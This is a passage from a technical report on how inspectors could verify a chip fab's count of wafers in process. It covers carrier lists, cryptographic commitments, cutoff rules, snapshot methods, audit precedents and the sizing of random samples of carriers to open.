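|---|---|---|
| Stocker | MCS, by shelf | The shelves are in a closed cabinet with a moving crane |
| Overhead or tool-front buffer | MCS, by position | Many shelves are above head height |
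| Overhead vehicle | MCS, by vehicle | The carrier is moving |
| Load port | MES and tool log | Some or all of the wafers may be inside the tool |
| Sorter | MES and tool log | Wafers are changing carriers |
| Carrier washer | MES or MCS | The box should be empty, with its wafers in another box |
| Manual rack or cart | MES, if someone enters it | No sensor confirms the entry |
| Wafer bank | MES or warehouse system | Wafers may wait there for months |
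| Shipping area | Warehouse system | The wafers may already be off the fab's books |
| Linked building | MCS of either building | Each building's list may leave the carrier to the other |

A wafer bank is a store of partly finished wafers that the operator keeps until orders arrive. An agreement should state that these wafers count as work in progress, because the operator could resume processing them at any time. Blank wafers, for which Muratec sells a separate stocker, enter the count when the fab starts them. The agreement therefore also has to define a start, for example as the moment a wafer first leaves the blank store.

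Overhead tracks can run between floors and from one building to another. If the agreement covered only one building, an operator could send carriers across a bridge just before the count without taking them outdoors. Inspectors should treat all buildings on a shared track as one area with one list.

### From the list to the floor, and from the floor to the list

To confirm that the listed carriers exist, inspectors would sample lines from the list and read each carrier's tag with their own device. If 80 of the 6,000 lines were false, a sample of 220 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. False lines would mean that wafers had left without a record, or that the operator had invented carriers to make the totals agree. A carrier may move while an inspector is on the way to it, so the sample also needs rules for carriers that move during the count.

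Carrier locations are harder to check in stockers. When an inspector asks for a carrier, the crane brings it to a port, but the operator's software decides which shelf the crane visits. The inspector can therefore confirm that the carrier exists, but not that it was in its listed location. To check the location, inspectors would have to look through a service door or attach a camera to the crane.

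To find unlisted carriers, inspectors have to start from the floor and check what they find against the list. They have no complete list of carriers to sample from, so they choose positions in the building at random, look at what is there, and ask for the corresponding entry. At each occupied position, both the tag and the location should match the list, because an operator could give two carriers the same identifier and use one record to cover both.

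Positions listed as vacant deserve most of the attention. The list accounts for only 6,000 of the 6,080 carriers. Since two carriers cannot occupy one position, the other 80 must be in positions that the operator has declared vacant or left off the floor plan. The table compares random samples from all 10,000 positions with random samples from the 4,000 declared vacant, ignoring empty carriers.

| Positions inspected | Chance of finding an unlisted carrier, sampling all 10,000 positions | Sampling the 4,000 declared vacant | Sampling the 4,000, with half of the 80 carriers hidden off the plan |
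|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 64% | 40% |
| 100 | 55% | 87% | 64% |
| 150 | 70% | 95% | 78% |
| 200 | 80% | 98% | 87% |

Inspectors can check most supposedly vacant positions with a glance or a photograph, so checking 150 of them is a modest job. This would give a 95 percent chance of catching an operator who had left all 80 hidden carriers in normal storage. The check would miss a full carrier declared as empty. It would also have no chance of catching an operator who had moved all 80 to places missing from the plan, however many positions the inspectors visited.

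Inspectors need to verify the floor plan separately. Vehicles can deliver only along the track, and the control software needs a complete map of it. The layout that Gu and colleagues simulated has 4,257 one-way track segments and 608 destinations. Inspectors could walk the fab's entire track with the operator's map, number every shelf and port below it, and ask about any branch or gap that does not match the map. They would repeat part of the walk whenever the operator installed tools or changed the track.

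Rooms away from the track are harder to check. An operator could probably leave a closed carrier in one for a day or two, even if moisture and chemical vapors eventually damaged some layers. Inspectors would need access to every room reachable by cart, including the floor below the cleanroom, which holds pumps and other support equipment. They could seal rarely used rooms and watch the few ports where staff take carriers off the automated system, because hiding 80 carriers would normally require staff to remove all 80 by hand in a short time.

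### What auditors require of running records

An MES keeps a very detailed version of what accountants call perpetual inventory records, which are stock figures updated with every transaction. International Standard on Auditing 501 requires auditors to attend a company's physical count if the inventory is material and attendance is practicable. Its guidance describes test counts from the count records to the goods and from the goods to the count records. Under the guidance, differences between a count and the perpetual records may mean that the company's controls are not working.

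The American standard for audits of listed companies, AS 2510, is more flexible about timing. A company with reliable perpetual records can spread its counts over the year, or count a statistical sample if the method is about as accurate as a full count. Auditors must still make or observe some counts, because testing the accounting records alone cannot establish the quantities.

American auditors adopted this rule after the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out, in 1938, to have reported about $10 million of inventory that did not exist. Its president and his accomplices had forged matching purchase orders, invoices and shipping papers. The company's auditors, following normal practice at the time, had never looked at the goods.

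Auditors mostly worry about invented stock, because a larger inventory makes a company look more profitable. Chip inspectors also need to find undeclared wafers, so they should put more of their effort than auditors do into searching the floor. Auditing is still a useful precedent, because listed chipmakers report the value of their unfinished wafers every year, and their auditors must already be observing some kind of count or testing a substitute for one. No fab appears to have published a detailed account of its method.

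### When one operator controls all the records

An operator with 80 unlisted carriers has to get them through the fab's own automation. In Critical Manufacturing's standard setup, the MES puts a carrier on hold at a tool's input port unless it contains a lot due for a step there. Staff could switch the tools offline and load them by hand, but 80 carriers would need about 37 loadings an hour, day and night, and a large part of the workforce would know. The operator could much more easily leave the hidden lots in the real MES and filter them out of the copy that inspectors receive.

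Comparing the MES with the MCS and the tool logs makes it harder for the operator to filter out hidden carriers. Those carriers would go through nearly 900 steps a day, and at 50 events a step the operator would have to remove more than 44,000 events a day from the tool logs alone. A short program could do this, since the events include an identifier for the lot, wafer or carrier. Filling the gaps would take more work, because the operator would have to invent plausible activity. Otherwise, a scanner would appear to stand idle while it used power and chemicals, and vehicles would appear to make hundreds of trips a day with nothing on board.

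Agreement between the three systems is therefore good evidence against clerical error and careless fraud, but weak evidence against fraud by a careful operator with months to prepare. Cybersecurity does not help much either. The IEEE roadmap lists protecting production data from unauthorized changes, from inside or outside the fab, as a major challenge, but inspectors fear changes that the operator would authorize.

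Some disagreement between the MES and the MCS is normal. The Google Patents application describes a fault in which a delivery failed, the vehicle took the carrier to a stocker, and the MCS reported the new location. The MES did not process the message and kept showing the carrier as delivered to the tool. The inventors reproduced the fault in a test environment. Newer software may well handle this case better, but a list should still give the location from both systems and mark every mismatch. Records with no mismatches would be suspicious in a fab that makes tens of thousands of moves a day.

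Records held by someone other than the operator would be stronger evidence than the operator's own. Equipment makers that service vehicles or tools remotely may have their own copies of usage counts, which inspectors could request directly. But these makers depend on the operator's business, so they are only partly independent.

Inspectors could also install their own tag readers. HERMOS's *SEMI E84 Integration for Carrier Handoff* describes a commercial reader that connects to the handoff between a load port and an overhead vehicle and can identify the carrier during the transfer. Installing readers at the stocker ports would take far fewer devices than installing them at 2,600 load ports and would still cover many movements, but it would miss carriers that went directly from tool to tool. The radio technology could differ between fabs, because E99 standardizes the reader's interface but,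 as Kontron AIS's *SEMI E99* notes, leaves the reading technology open.

The tags are not secure. E99 covers devices that write to tags as well as read them, so an operator may be able to change a carrier's identity in seconds. Inspectors could instead attach their own tamper-evident label to every carrier in the fab, full or empty. Any carrier without a label would then be a violation, whatever the records showed, and inspectors could spot it from a distance. The labels would have to survive the carrier washer and shed no particles, and the operator would need a supervised way to introduce new carriers. The reference fab would need well over 6,000 labels, which would make labeling a large job at the first count but a much smaller one at later counts.

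Stockers may offer another control point. A patent on USPTO.report, *Segregating wafer carrier types in semiconductor storage devices*, covers an input port that detects a carrier, identifies its type, model and material, and takes action if the material is incompatible with the stocker. A similar port could reject carriers without an inspector's label, though the operator could disable the check unless inspectors controlled it.

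Cameras would be most useful at the exits, manual ports and storeroom doors, where few carriers should pass and images would reveal little about the process. A camera on a ceiling vehicle could photograph every overhead buffer along the track, covering thousands of positions without ladders. It would also film the arrangement of the tools, so the operator would probably insist on a narrow field of view and on reviewing the images before they left the building.

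The easiest measure is to make the operator commit to the list before the inspectors choose their sample. Otherwise, staff could add an unlisted carrier to the MES as soon as an inspector found it. The IAEA's electronic mailbox serves the same purpose at nuclear fuel plants. A chipmaker may object that a complete list, updated every hour, would reveal its customers' orders and the progress of each product.

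The operator can use cryptography to commit to the full list without revealing all of it. The operator writes one line for each of the 10,000 positions, including the vacant ones, and computes a hash of each line, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The operator then combines the codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single code remains. The operator gives the inspectors only that code in advance. When they later pick a position, the operator shows them its line and the 14 intermediate codes that connect it to the final one, so they can check that nobody has changed the line. Each line also includes a random number, so that inspectors cannot discover its contents by trying every likely product and step.

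Inspectors would still need the number of wafers at every position to add up the inventory, so the operator would have to disclose those counts and keep only the product codes and process steps secret. Giving each vacant position its own line matters for the floor search, because if an inspector finds a full carrier on a shelf whose committed line shows it as vacant, the operator cannot later substitute a line that lists the carrier.

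## Fixing the cutoff while wafers keep moving

A list of carriers describes a single moment, but inspectors need hours or days to check it, and the carriers keep moving during the check. Inspectors who worked through the building area by area would count some carriers twice and miss others. The agreement therefore needs a cutoff, a stated moment that the count refers to, and rules for deciding whether each movement came before or after it.

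### How often carriers move

The reference fab's two million lot-steps a month come to about 67,000 a day, or 0.77 a second. Each step requires one transport, or two if the carrier stops in storage on the way, so the fab makes between 0.8 and 1.5 transports a second.

Gu and colleagues simulated similar rates of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 new tasks a second, and a backlog built up at every rate. With 150 vehicles and the routing method their paper proposes, the system completed 588, 916 and 1,182 tasks, respectively, in runs of 1,000 seconds. A real fab with the reference fab's traffic might need more vehicles or a better layout, but the simulation covered only one layout and nobody has checked it against a physical system.

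The same runs suggest how many carriers are in transit at any moment. With 150 or 200 vehicles, the average task took about two to three and a half minutes. At one task a second, Little's law gives 120 to 210 carriers on a vehicle or waiting for one. That is 2 to 3.5 percent of the stock and more than the 80 hidden carriers in the earlier examples, so inspectors cannot ignore carriers in transit.

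### What a timing error does

If the cutoff time in the records is uncertain by ten minutes, and carriers make one movement a second, about 600 movements could fall on either side of the cutoff, and up to a tenth of the locations on the list could be wrong. In that time, only about half a lot enters the fab and half a lot leaves, on average.

| Uncertainty in the cutoff | Carrier movements affected | Wafers entering the fab | Wafers leaving the fab |
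|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 minutes | 600 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 69 | 69 |
| 8 hours | 28,800 | 560 | 560 |
| 24 hours | 86,400 | 1,670 | 1,670 |

An error in the cutoff time therefore affects the total number of wafers much less than the list of their locations. The cutoff would have to be off by 3.6 hours before the wafers entering reached 250, the low end of Baker's range for a serious violation. In normal production, the wafers leaving would cancel most of that error. An operator could prevent this by holding back new starts while shipping finished lots, so inspectors should still record the wafers entering and leaving.

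A slow count can also distort the total. Suppose a team took two days to walk past all 10,000 positions in the reference fab while carriers moved at random among them. A carrier that moves about every two hours would occupy some 22 positions, and the team would have about a 1 in 22 chance of passing it during any one stay. The chance of missing it every time is (21/22)²², or 36 percent. The team would miss more than 2,000 carriers and count about 1,600 others more than once. These errors partly cancel, but the total would typically still be off by around 50 carriers, or more than 1,000 wafers. By reading the tags, the team could identify the double counts, but it could not tell whether the missed carriers exist.

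Nuclear regulators allow some lag in tracking items that have just moved. *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Fundamental Nuclear Material Control Plan* (Joy, 1995), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls for a uranium fuel plant to know the quantity and location of every item, with a possible exception for items it created, moved or used up in the past eight hours. The average carrier in the reference fab starts almost four new steps in eight hours, so the same exception would cover nearly the whole stock. A fab would need to limit the exception to the past few minutes.

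### Stopping all or part of the fab

The simplest solution is to stop all movement. The operator would tell the MES to start no new process steps and the MCS to accept no new transport tasks, and the vehicles would finish their current deliveries. In the simulations with 150 or 200 vehicles, 95 percent of tasks finished within about 4.5 to 6.5 minutes, so the tracks should be nearly clear within ten minutes. Inspectors could then read tags and photograph shelves with no risk of recording a carrier in two places.

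A freeze is also easy to police, because any moving carrier breaks the rules and an inspector can see it without reading a log. But the process tools will still hold wafers, some of them in furnace runs that last for hours. Some lots also have to reach their next step within a limited time or the wafers deteriorate. These time limits and the lost production make a freeze of many hours unattractive.

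Fuel plants normally stop for a count, but Joy's guide permits a "dynamic" inventory of running equipment. The measurement uncertainty of the whole material balance must stay within 0.25 percent of the active inventory, a measure of the material handled in the period. A fab's uncertainty would come almost entirely from timing and bookkeeping. An agreement could set a similar limit on the number of wafers whose status at the cutoff is uncertain.

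Inspectors could instead freeze one bay at a time. They would stop traffic into and out of the bay, count its carriers, reopen it and move on to the next until they had covered the whole fab. This works only if someone guards the boundary between the counted and uncounted parts. The guard has to count any carrier entering the counted part unless the team has already counted it. Carriers going the other way need a mark or a tag record so that the team does not count them again.

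When half the fab has been counted, a quarter of all transports will cross from the uncounted half to the counted half if destinations are random. In the reference fab, that is 12 to 23 carriers a minute, which is too many to record by hand but manageable for tag readers on the connecting tracks. Separate buildings work better than bays as counting areas because only a few bridges connect them.

### A consistent snapshot

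Computer scientists faced the same problem when recording the state of a network whose machines keep exchanging messages. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares it to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too big for one picture, and the photographers cannot stop the birds, so they must combine pictures taken at slightly different times.

Their simplest example has two machines that pass one token back and forth. If an observer records the first machine while it holds the token, and the connection once the token is on it, the combined record contains two tokens. If the observer records the connection before the token leaves the machine, and the machine afterward, the record contains none. A carrier moving between two bays can cause the same errors.

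Chandy and Lamport's solution needs no common clock. Applied to a fab, with bays in place of machines and carriers in place of messages, it would work as follows:

1. Staff in one bay list the carriers there. Before another carrier leaves, they send a marker along every route out of the bay.
2. When the first marker reaches another bay, staff there immediately list their own carriers and send markers along their own outgoing routes. They record the route that brought the marker as empty.
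3. On every other incoming route, they note each carrier that arrives after they made their list but before that route's marker arrives. These carriers were in transit.
4. When every bay has received a marker on every incoming route, the inspectors combine the bay lists with the lists of carriers in transit.

A carrier that left before its bay made its list travels ahead of the marker, so it appears either on the next bay's list or among the carriers in transit. A carrier that left afterward travels behind the marker, and by the time it arrives, the next bay has already finished its list. Each carrier therefore appears exactly once. For any route, the arithmetic is:

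carriers in transit = departures before the sending bay's list − arrivals before the receiving bay's list

If the logs give a negative result, a carrier appears to have arrived before it left, so either a record is missing or a clock is wrong.

The method assumes that messages arrive in the order they were sent and that none are lost. Ceiling vehicles can break the first assumption. They cannot pass each other on a single track, but a routing program may send two of them to the same bay by different routes, and the second may arrive first. Inspectors could avoid relying on arrival order by labeling each carrier's transfer record, instead of sending a separate marker, to show whether the carrier left before or after the sending bay made its list. A bay that had not yet made its list would have to do so before accepting a carrier labeled "after". Each bay would also declare how many "before"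 carriers it had sent, so that inspectors would know when all of them had arrived.

Carriers in transit would need a tag reading at both ends of the trip and would have to stay closed on the way. They would also need a deadline, because otherwise an operator could claim that any missing carrier was still on a vehicle. Nearly all trips in the simulation took less than seven minutes, so inspectors could reasonably look for any carrier still "in transit" after 15 minutes.

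The snapshot may show an arrangement of carriers that never existed at any moment. Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through that arrangement on its way from its state at the start of the recording to its state at the end. This is enough for a count, because moving a carrier between bays does not change the number of wafers. Inspectors would need clocks to determine where a particular carrier was at a given time.

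Chandy and Lamport designed the method mainly to detect stable properties, which remain true once they become true. A surplus of wafers is not stable if the operator can ship the extra carriers while inspectors are still adding up the lists. If inspectors watch the exits from the start of the snapshot, any surplus it reveals must still be in the building when they finish.

The computers in the original paper follow the rules, but a fab operator may not. Staff in one bay could leave a carrier off their list and pass it to another bay with an "after" label, as if they had already counted it. Inspectors would have to compare the labels with the lists and collect some of the tag readings themselves.

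### Working back to the cutoff

The method that disturbs production least uses the movement log, which comes mainly from the MCS. The operator commits to a list of carriers and their positions at the cutoff, and the fab keeps running. When inspectors later find a carrier, they use the log to trace it back to its position at the cutoff and check that position against the list.

Suppose the cutoff is noon. At 15:20 an inspector reads the tag of a carrier on an overhead shelf. According to the log, a vehicle put the carrier there at 14:05 after collecting it from an etcher. It had reached the etcher at 12:40 from a stocker, where it had been since 10:10. The noon list should therefore place the carrier in that stocker. If inspectors read a tag before noon, they follow the log forward to noon.

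This takes modest work for a sample. If inspectors examine 220 listed carriers an average of two hours after the cutoff, those carriers will have moved about 200 to 400 times in total since then. Software can trace these movements in seconds, and inspectors can check some of them against camera images or the tools' own records.

The total can be traced back in the same way:

wafers at the cutoff = wafers counted later − wafers started since + wafers shipped or scrapped since

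If the fab holds 150,040 wafers at 18:00 and has started 425, shipped 400 and scrapped 10 since noon, it held 150,025 at noon.

Financial auditors call these adjustments roll-back and roll-forward, and they have rules for them. The AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires auditors who attend a count on a different date from the accounts to gather evidence that the company properly recorded the changes in between. In the United States, *AS 2510*, a standard from the company audit regulator PCAOB, requires "appropriate tests of intervening transactions." Under the AUASB's guidance, *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, whether another date can be used depends on how well the company controls changes in its inventory. The guidance also suggests that auditors copy the details of movements around the cutoff during the count, so they can check the accounting later.

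These rules fit a fab well, but they rely on the company's controls. An auditor can usually test those controls over a year, whereas chip inspectors have to allow for an operator who designed the controls to deceive them. A shorter interval between the cutoff and the observation leaves fewer log entries for the operator to falsify and for the inspectors to check. American guidance on fraud from the PCAOB suggests counting close to the end of the reporting period to limit manipulation, and in some cases counting without notice or at all locations on the same date. An operator with several fabs should likewise use the same cutoff at all of them.

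If the operator deposits a list every hour, inspectors could also set the cutoff in the past. They would arrive unannounced and use the latest list deposited before they reached the gate. On average, that list would be half an hour old.

Working backward is weakest when a carrier does not appear on the list. The operator may say that it was empty at noon, or that its wafers entered the fab afterward. Inspectors can often settle the second claim by examining the wafers. A wafer that entered production two hours ago has been through about one step and should be nearly bare, so wafers with several patterned layers must have been in process at noon. If the operator says that the carrier was empty, another carrier must have held those wafers at noon, and the transfer record should identify it.

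Working backward seems best for most of the stock, with short local freezes for the carriers inspectors want to examine and a guard on the exits throughout. A complete freeze would be more useful at the first inspection, when nobody yet knows how reliable the movement log is.

### Rules for events near the cutoff

The operator and the inspectors should agree in advance on when each kind of event takes effect. The rules suggested in the table rely on physical events wherever possible.

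| Event | When it takes effect | What settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | The wafer leaves the blank store | The store's log and the surface of the wafer |
| Transport | The vehicle sets the carrier down | Handoff records from the vehicle and the port |
| Lot split or merger | The sorter places the last wafer | The sorter's slot-by-slot log and a look inside both carriers |
| Rework | It does not change the count | Wafer identifiers and the log of the repeated steps |
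| Scrap | The wafer goes into a sealed bin | The wafer or its pieces |
| Shipment | The carrier passes the exit | Exit camera and the receiving plant's records |

Splits can cause large errors for a few minutes. Suppose a sorter is moving ten wafers out of a lot of 25 at noon. If the MES has created the new lot but not yet reduced the old one, the list shows 35 wafers. If it reduced the old lot first, the list shows 15. Inspectors should treat the two carriers as one item until the sorter has finished, since together they hold 25 wafers throughout. Merging lots can cause the same errors.

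Rework means repeating a step that went wrong, for example by stripping off a badly exposed coating and applying a new one. If only some wafers in a lot need it, the fab may put them in a temporary lot while the others wait, which can produce the same double entry as a split. Rework also moves the lot backward in the process, and software that looks for suspicious records should not treat that as an error. But if the records show far more rework for one lot than for others, the fab may be using it to hide the processing of undeclared wafers.

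Scrap needs a strict rule because a false database entry is easy to make. If a wafer breaks at 11:55, its pieces may still be in the machine at noon, and the MES may not show the loss until someone clears them out. Under the rule in the table, the wafer stays in the inventory until its pieces are in the bin. An operator who reports 30 wafers as scrap must therefore be able to show inspectors the 30 wafers or their remains. The bins should stay sealed until inspectors have checked their contents against the log.

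A shipment can have several dates, such as when the last process step ends, when staff pack the carrier, when it leaves the building and when the customer receives an invoice. If the production system stops counting a lot when its last process step ends, but the shipping records count it only once it leaves the building, a lot waiting at the dock will be missing from both. The reference fab ships a lot about every 22 minutes, so a six-hour wait at the dock could leave about 16 lots, or 400 wafers, unaccounted for. The exit from the building is the best dividing line because inspectors can watch it. They can also ask the receiving plant how many wafers arrived, much as the IAEA compares the quantity a shipper declares with the quantity the receiver measures.

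Lots due to leave soon should be checked first. Joy's guide has a similar rule for uranium. If unsealed material will enter another process before the accounts are settled, the plant should remeasure or otherwise confirm it first.

### Wrong clocks and late entries

Two systems whose clocks disagree may record different times for the same event. The IEEE roadmap states that fabs need highly accurate time stamps and a common time across the factory, but it still lists synchronization among the problems with factory data. SEMI's E148 standard specifies a common protocol for synchronizing clocks and lets other systems check whether a clock is synchronized. A report from NIST, the American standards institute, discusses methods such as the Network Time Protocol, which computers use to correct their clocks by exchanging messages. Process engineers may need time stamps accurate to a fraction of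 a second, but a wafer count can tolerate errors of several seconds.

A wrong clock in the MCS affects far more lots than a wrong clock in one tool. If the reference fab has 1,314 tools, each handles about 51 lot-steps a day, so a tool whose clock is ten minutes off will put a lot on the wrong side of the cutoff only about one time in three. If the MCS clock is ten minutes off, all of the roughly 600 movements in that interval are in doubt.

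Inspectors can measure such errors without trusting either clock. When a vehicle delivers a carrier, both the vehicle and the tool record the handoff. If the tool's time is consistently four minutes later than the vehicle's over hundreds of deliveries, one clock is four minutes off and inspectors can correct for it. They could find out which clock is wrong by timing a few deliveries with their own. A difference that varies widely between deliveries suggests delayed messages or edited records rather than a wrong clock.

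Some events that happen before the cutoff are recorded after it. If the cutoff is noon, a technician may break a wafer at 11:50 and record it at 12:20, so the log should contain both the time of the event and the time of the entry. But if late entries are allowed, an operator could explain away a discrepancy after inspectors have found it by adding a "forgotten" entry dated before the cutoff.

The agreement could allow late entries for an hour after the cutoff, if they arrive before the inspectors announce their sample. Later entries would need physical evidence, such as a broken wafer or an alarm in the tool's log. The operator could also deposit a hash of the movement log every hour, which would expose any entry inserted into an earlier hour. The operator could still make honest corrections as new entries, as in nuclear accounting, where each correction has to identify the earlier entry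 it changes.

The IAEA's glossary describes near-real-time systems that automatically match the events an operator declares with those that safeguards equipment detects in the plant. At a fab, the inspectors' own tag readers could detect carrier movements. If the operator declared a movement that the readers didn't pick up, a reader might be faulty. A reading with no declared movement would be more serious, because it would mean a carrier had moved without appearing in the log.

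A fab has less time than a nuclear plant to resolve a discrepancy. Joy's guide gives American fuel plants 60 days from the start of an inventory to complete an investigation, with extensions in special cases. In the reference fab, two-thirds of the wafers present at the cutoff would have left the building by then. Inspectors would therefore need the right to put a disputed carrier on hold immediately and keep it under seal until the operator had explained the discrepancy.

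## Opening a sample of carriers

A carrier's tag identifies only the box, so to check the wafers inside, inspectors have to open it, count the wafers and read the identifier engraved on each one. At five minutes a carrier, opening all 6,000 in the reference fab would take one machine three weeks, so inspectors would open a random sample. Under a formula that US regulators accept for uranium fuel plants, a sample of 336 carriers would give a 90 percent chance of detecting 1,000 misdeclared wafers. The check is good evidence that the wafers in a box are the ones on the list, but much weaker evidence of which chip they will become.

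### From selection to release

Inspectors draw the sample only after the operator has committed to the list. The operator may suspect that inspectors are choosing a particular customer's product, and the inspectors may fear that the operator can predict their choices. To address both concerns, the two sides could each choose a secret number, exchange hashes of the numbers, then reveal them and use the sum to seed a random number generator. They should repeat the draw for every ten carriers or so, because checking the whole sample takes many hours, and an operator who knew all of it at the start could correct the later carriers before anyone opened them.

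An inspector then finds the carrier, reads its tag and puts a numbered seal across the door before the carrier goes to the machine that will open it. If the operator can't produce a carrier within an agreed time, inspectors should treat the missing carrier as a defect until it turns up.

Any load port can open the carrier and scan its slots in seconds. Reading the wafers' identifiers takes longer, because the wafers sit about a centimeter apart and the identifier is on the back. A robot has to take each wafer out and hold it in front of a reader. Fabs already have machines that can do this, called sorters, which move wafers between carriers when a lot splits or a carrier needs cleaning.

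*Sorter Automatic Operations in A 300mm Fab* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2002) describes almost exactly the check inspectors would want. At a fab of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the sorter read the code on every wafer and compared it with the production database. The system highlighted any wafer that didn't match and put the lot on hold. TSMC wanted to catch misplaced wafers before they went through the wrong machine.

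Yaskawa's *Factory Automation Accessories* gives a sorter's top speed as 300 wafers an hour, and H-Square lists 350 for a simpler machine. A full carrier would therefore take four to five minutes, or perhaps eight with docking and purging. Yaskawa also makes sorters that fit inside a stocker, so many of the sampled carriers would not have to cross the fab.

The operator owns the sorter and its software, and could make them report whatever the list requires. Inspectors could test the sorter several times a day by slipping in a carrier they had packed themselves, with gaps and identifiers known only to them. Putting their own camera beside the robot would be better still. The IAEA shares instruments with plant operators under an arrangement it calls joint use, with written procedures to protect the independence of the agency's results.

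Most carriers have to go straight back into production, so inspectors put a numbered tag on the box and let it go. If they have read all 25 identifiers, releasing the wafers carries little risk, because if an operator moved them into another sampled carrier, the inspectors would find identifiers they had already recorded. A slot scan alone wouldn't reveal the move, so inspectors who only scan the slots would have to seal the carrier or keep it in view.

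### The mark on the back of the wafer

SEMI first published its T7 standard for wafer marks in 1997. The standard covers both blank and patterned wafers. The mark is a grid of dots, normally made with a laser, on the back of a 300-millimeter wafer. According to Barcodesoft, which sells software for generating the code, the grid has 8 rows and 32 columns and measures about 1 by 4 millimeters. It holds eight characters identifying the wafer, two identifying its supplier, and two check characters. *SEMI Wafer Marking Specifications*, a wafer reader manual on ManualsOnline, mentions an optional string of 12 ordinary characters beside the grid, which a person could read if the dots had worn away.

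The supplier of the blank wafer assigns the eight characters and has its own record of what it shipped. Inspectors could ask for the identifiers of every wafer sold to the fab and compare them with the recorded starts, the remaining blanks and the wafers in the sample. An identifier that appears in the supplier's records and on a wafer in process, but nowhere in the operator's list, would be hard to explain as a typing error.

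The code isn't secret, however, so anyone with a suitable laser could copy a valid one onto another wafer. The check characters catch reading errors but not forgeries. Inspectors could photograph the dots at high magnification and use their irregularities as a fingerprint, like the markings on the IAEA's simple seals. Nobody appears to have tested whether these irregularities would survive months of films, etching and cleaning on the back of the wafer.

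### Moisture and time limits

Opening a carrier exposes its wafers to the air around the machine. Moisture reacts with airborne contaminants on the wafer surface and leaves particles that cause defects, as *Investigation of the complex 3D flow structure* explains. Fabs therefore fill many carriers with dry nitrogen.

A carrier loses its protective dry atmosphere soon after its door opens. *Humidity Control for Front Opening Unified Pod after Opening Its Door* (2018) describes tests on a carrier that was dried to nearly zero humidity and then opened in a clean enclosure at about 43 percent. Without more dry air, the humidity inside rose to between 40 and 42 percent within four minutes, less time than a sorter needs to read 25 wafers. In further tests, dry air was blown into the carrier and across its opening. The best combination held the average humidity at 1.3 percent, but it used 250 liters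 a minute inside the carrier, and fabs generally stay below 130 because a strong flow shakes the wafers and stirs up particles. With only 80 liters a minute through porous tubes and a stronger curtain of air across the door, the humidity settled at about 7 percent. The test carriers held sensor frames instead of wafers, so a full carrier may behave somewhat differently.

Some sorters already have this protection. Brooks' *Spartan Sorters* describes an option that brings a carrier below 5 percent humidity within 85 seconds and keeps the nitrogen flowing while wafers move in and out. An agreement could require such a machine for every inspection.

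The added exposure is also small compared with a wafer's normal exposure. Entegris' *Yield Advantages Through Maintaining and Upgrading FOUP Populations* estimates that a carrier docks at 100 to 200 tools in an advanced fab, with its door open for up to 30 minutes each time. One more opening of eight minutes adds at most 1 percent to the number of openings.

The time limits between some process steps are a more serious constraint. They keep wafer surfaces from oxidizing or picking up contamination. Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Critical Queue Time Constraints into SMT2020 Simulation Models*, counted 12 to 42 time-limited stretches in each of ten simulated products' routes. Lots that exceed a limit probably have to be scrapped. An eight-minute check does no harm if the limit is 24 hours, as in an example from INFICON's *Managing Time Constraints between Process Steps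 in Wafer Fabs*, but a shorter limit may leave no time for the trip to a sorter and the wait for a free port.

If a lot is under a time limit, inspectors could check it at its next process tool, which has to open the carrier and scan the slots anyway. The scan gives them the number of wafers without an extra opening, and they can read the identifiers once the time limit no longer applies. The operator should enter every running time limit in the committed list. Otherwise, an operator trying to hide a carrier's contents could claim that the lot was urgent after inspectors picked it.

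### How many carriers to open

Joy's guide requires a uranium fuel plant to confirm that every listed item is present, but lets it remeasure the contents of only a random sample of unsealed items. It accepts the following formula for the size of the sample:

n = N[1 − 0.10^(x/g)]

In a fab, the terms would have these meanings:

- *n* is the number of carriers to open.
- *N* is the number of carriers in the stratum, the group from which inspectors draw the sample.
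- 0.10 is the accepted chance of missing the violation, which leaves a 90 percent chance of detecting it.
- *x* is the largest number of misdeclared wafers that one carrier can hold. In the guide, it is the largest amount of uranium-235 in one item.
- *g* is the detection quantity, the smallest number of misdeclared wafers that the inspection is designed to find.

An operator with *g* misdeclared wafers needs at least *g*/*x* carriers to hold them. Each of these carriers has a 1 − *n*/*N* chance of being left out of the sample. If these chances were independent, the probability that all *g*/*x* carriers are left out would be (1 − *n*/*N*)^(*g*/*x*). Setting this equal to 0.10 and solving for *n* gives the formula.

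The chances aren't quite independent, because inspectors don't open the same carrier twice. If one bad carrier stays out of the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it. The exact chance of missing all *D* bad carriers comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

(N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

The table compares the two methods for the reference fab, with *N* = 6,000 and 25 misdeclared wafers in every bad carrier.

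| Misdeclared wafers to detect | Bad carriers | Carriers to open (formula) | Carriers to open (exact) | Share of all carriers | Hours on one sorter, at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 1,235 | 1,234 | 21% | 103 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 336 | 335 | 5.6% | 28 |
| 2,500 | 100 | 137 | 136 | 2.3% | 11 |
| 5,000 | 200 | 69 | 68 | 1.2% | 6 |

In each case, the formula gives a sample size one carrier larger than necessary, so inspectors can safely use it. The IAEA's version has only two differences: it uses the average content of an item instead of the maximum, and it rounds the number of bad items up to a whole number.

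The choice of detection quantity matters far more. Detecting 250 wafers, the low end of the range from Baker's estimate, takes 18 times as many openings as detecting 5,000. For a fuel plant with chemical processing, Joy's guide caps the detection quantity at 1.3 percent of the material that enters or leaves the process in a year, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, whichever is larger. The same percentage of the reference fab's 600,000 yearly starts would be 7,800 wafers. Inspectors would need to open only 45 carriers, but they could miss enough wafers for more than 300,000 AI chips. The rule is too lenient for chips, since it is meant for low-enriched uranium, which nobody can use directly in a bomb.

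An operator could also put fewer misdeclared wafers in each carrier and use more carriers.

| Misdeclared wafers in each bad carrier | Carriers to open to detect 250 wafers | To detect 1,000 | To detect 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,235 | 336 | 69 |
| 10 | 528 | 137 | 28 |
| 5 | 271 | 69 | 14 |
| 1 | 56 | 14 | 3 |

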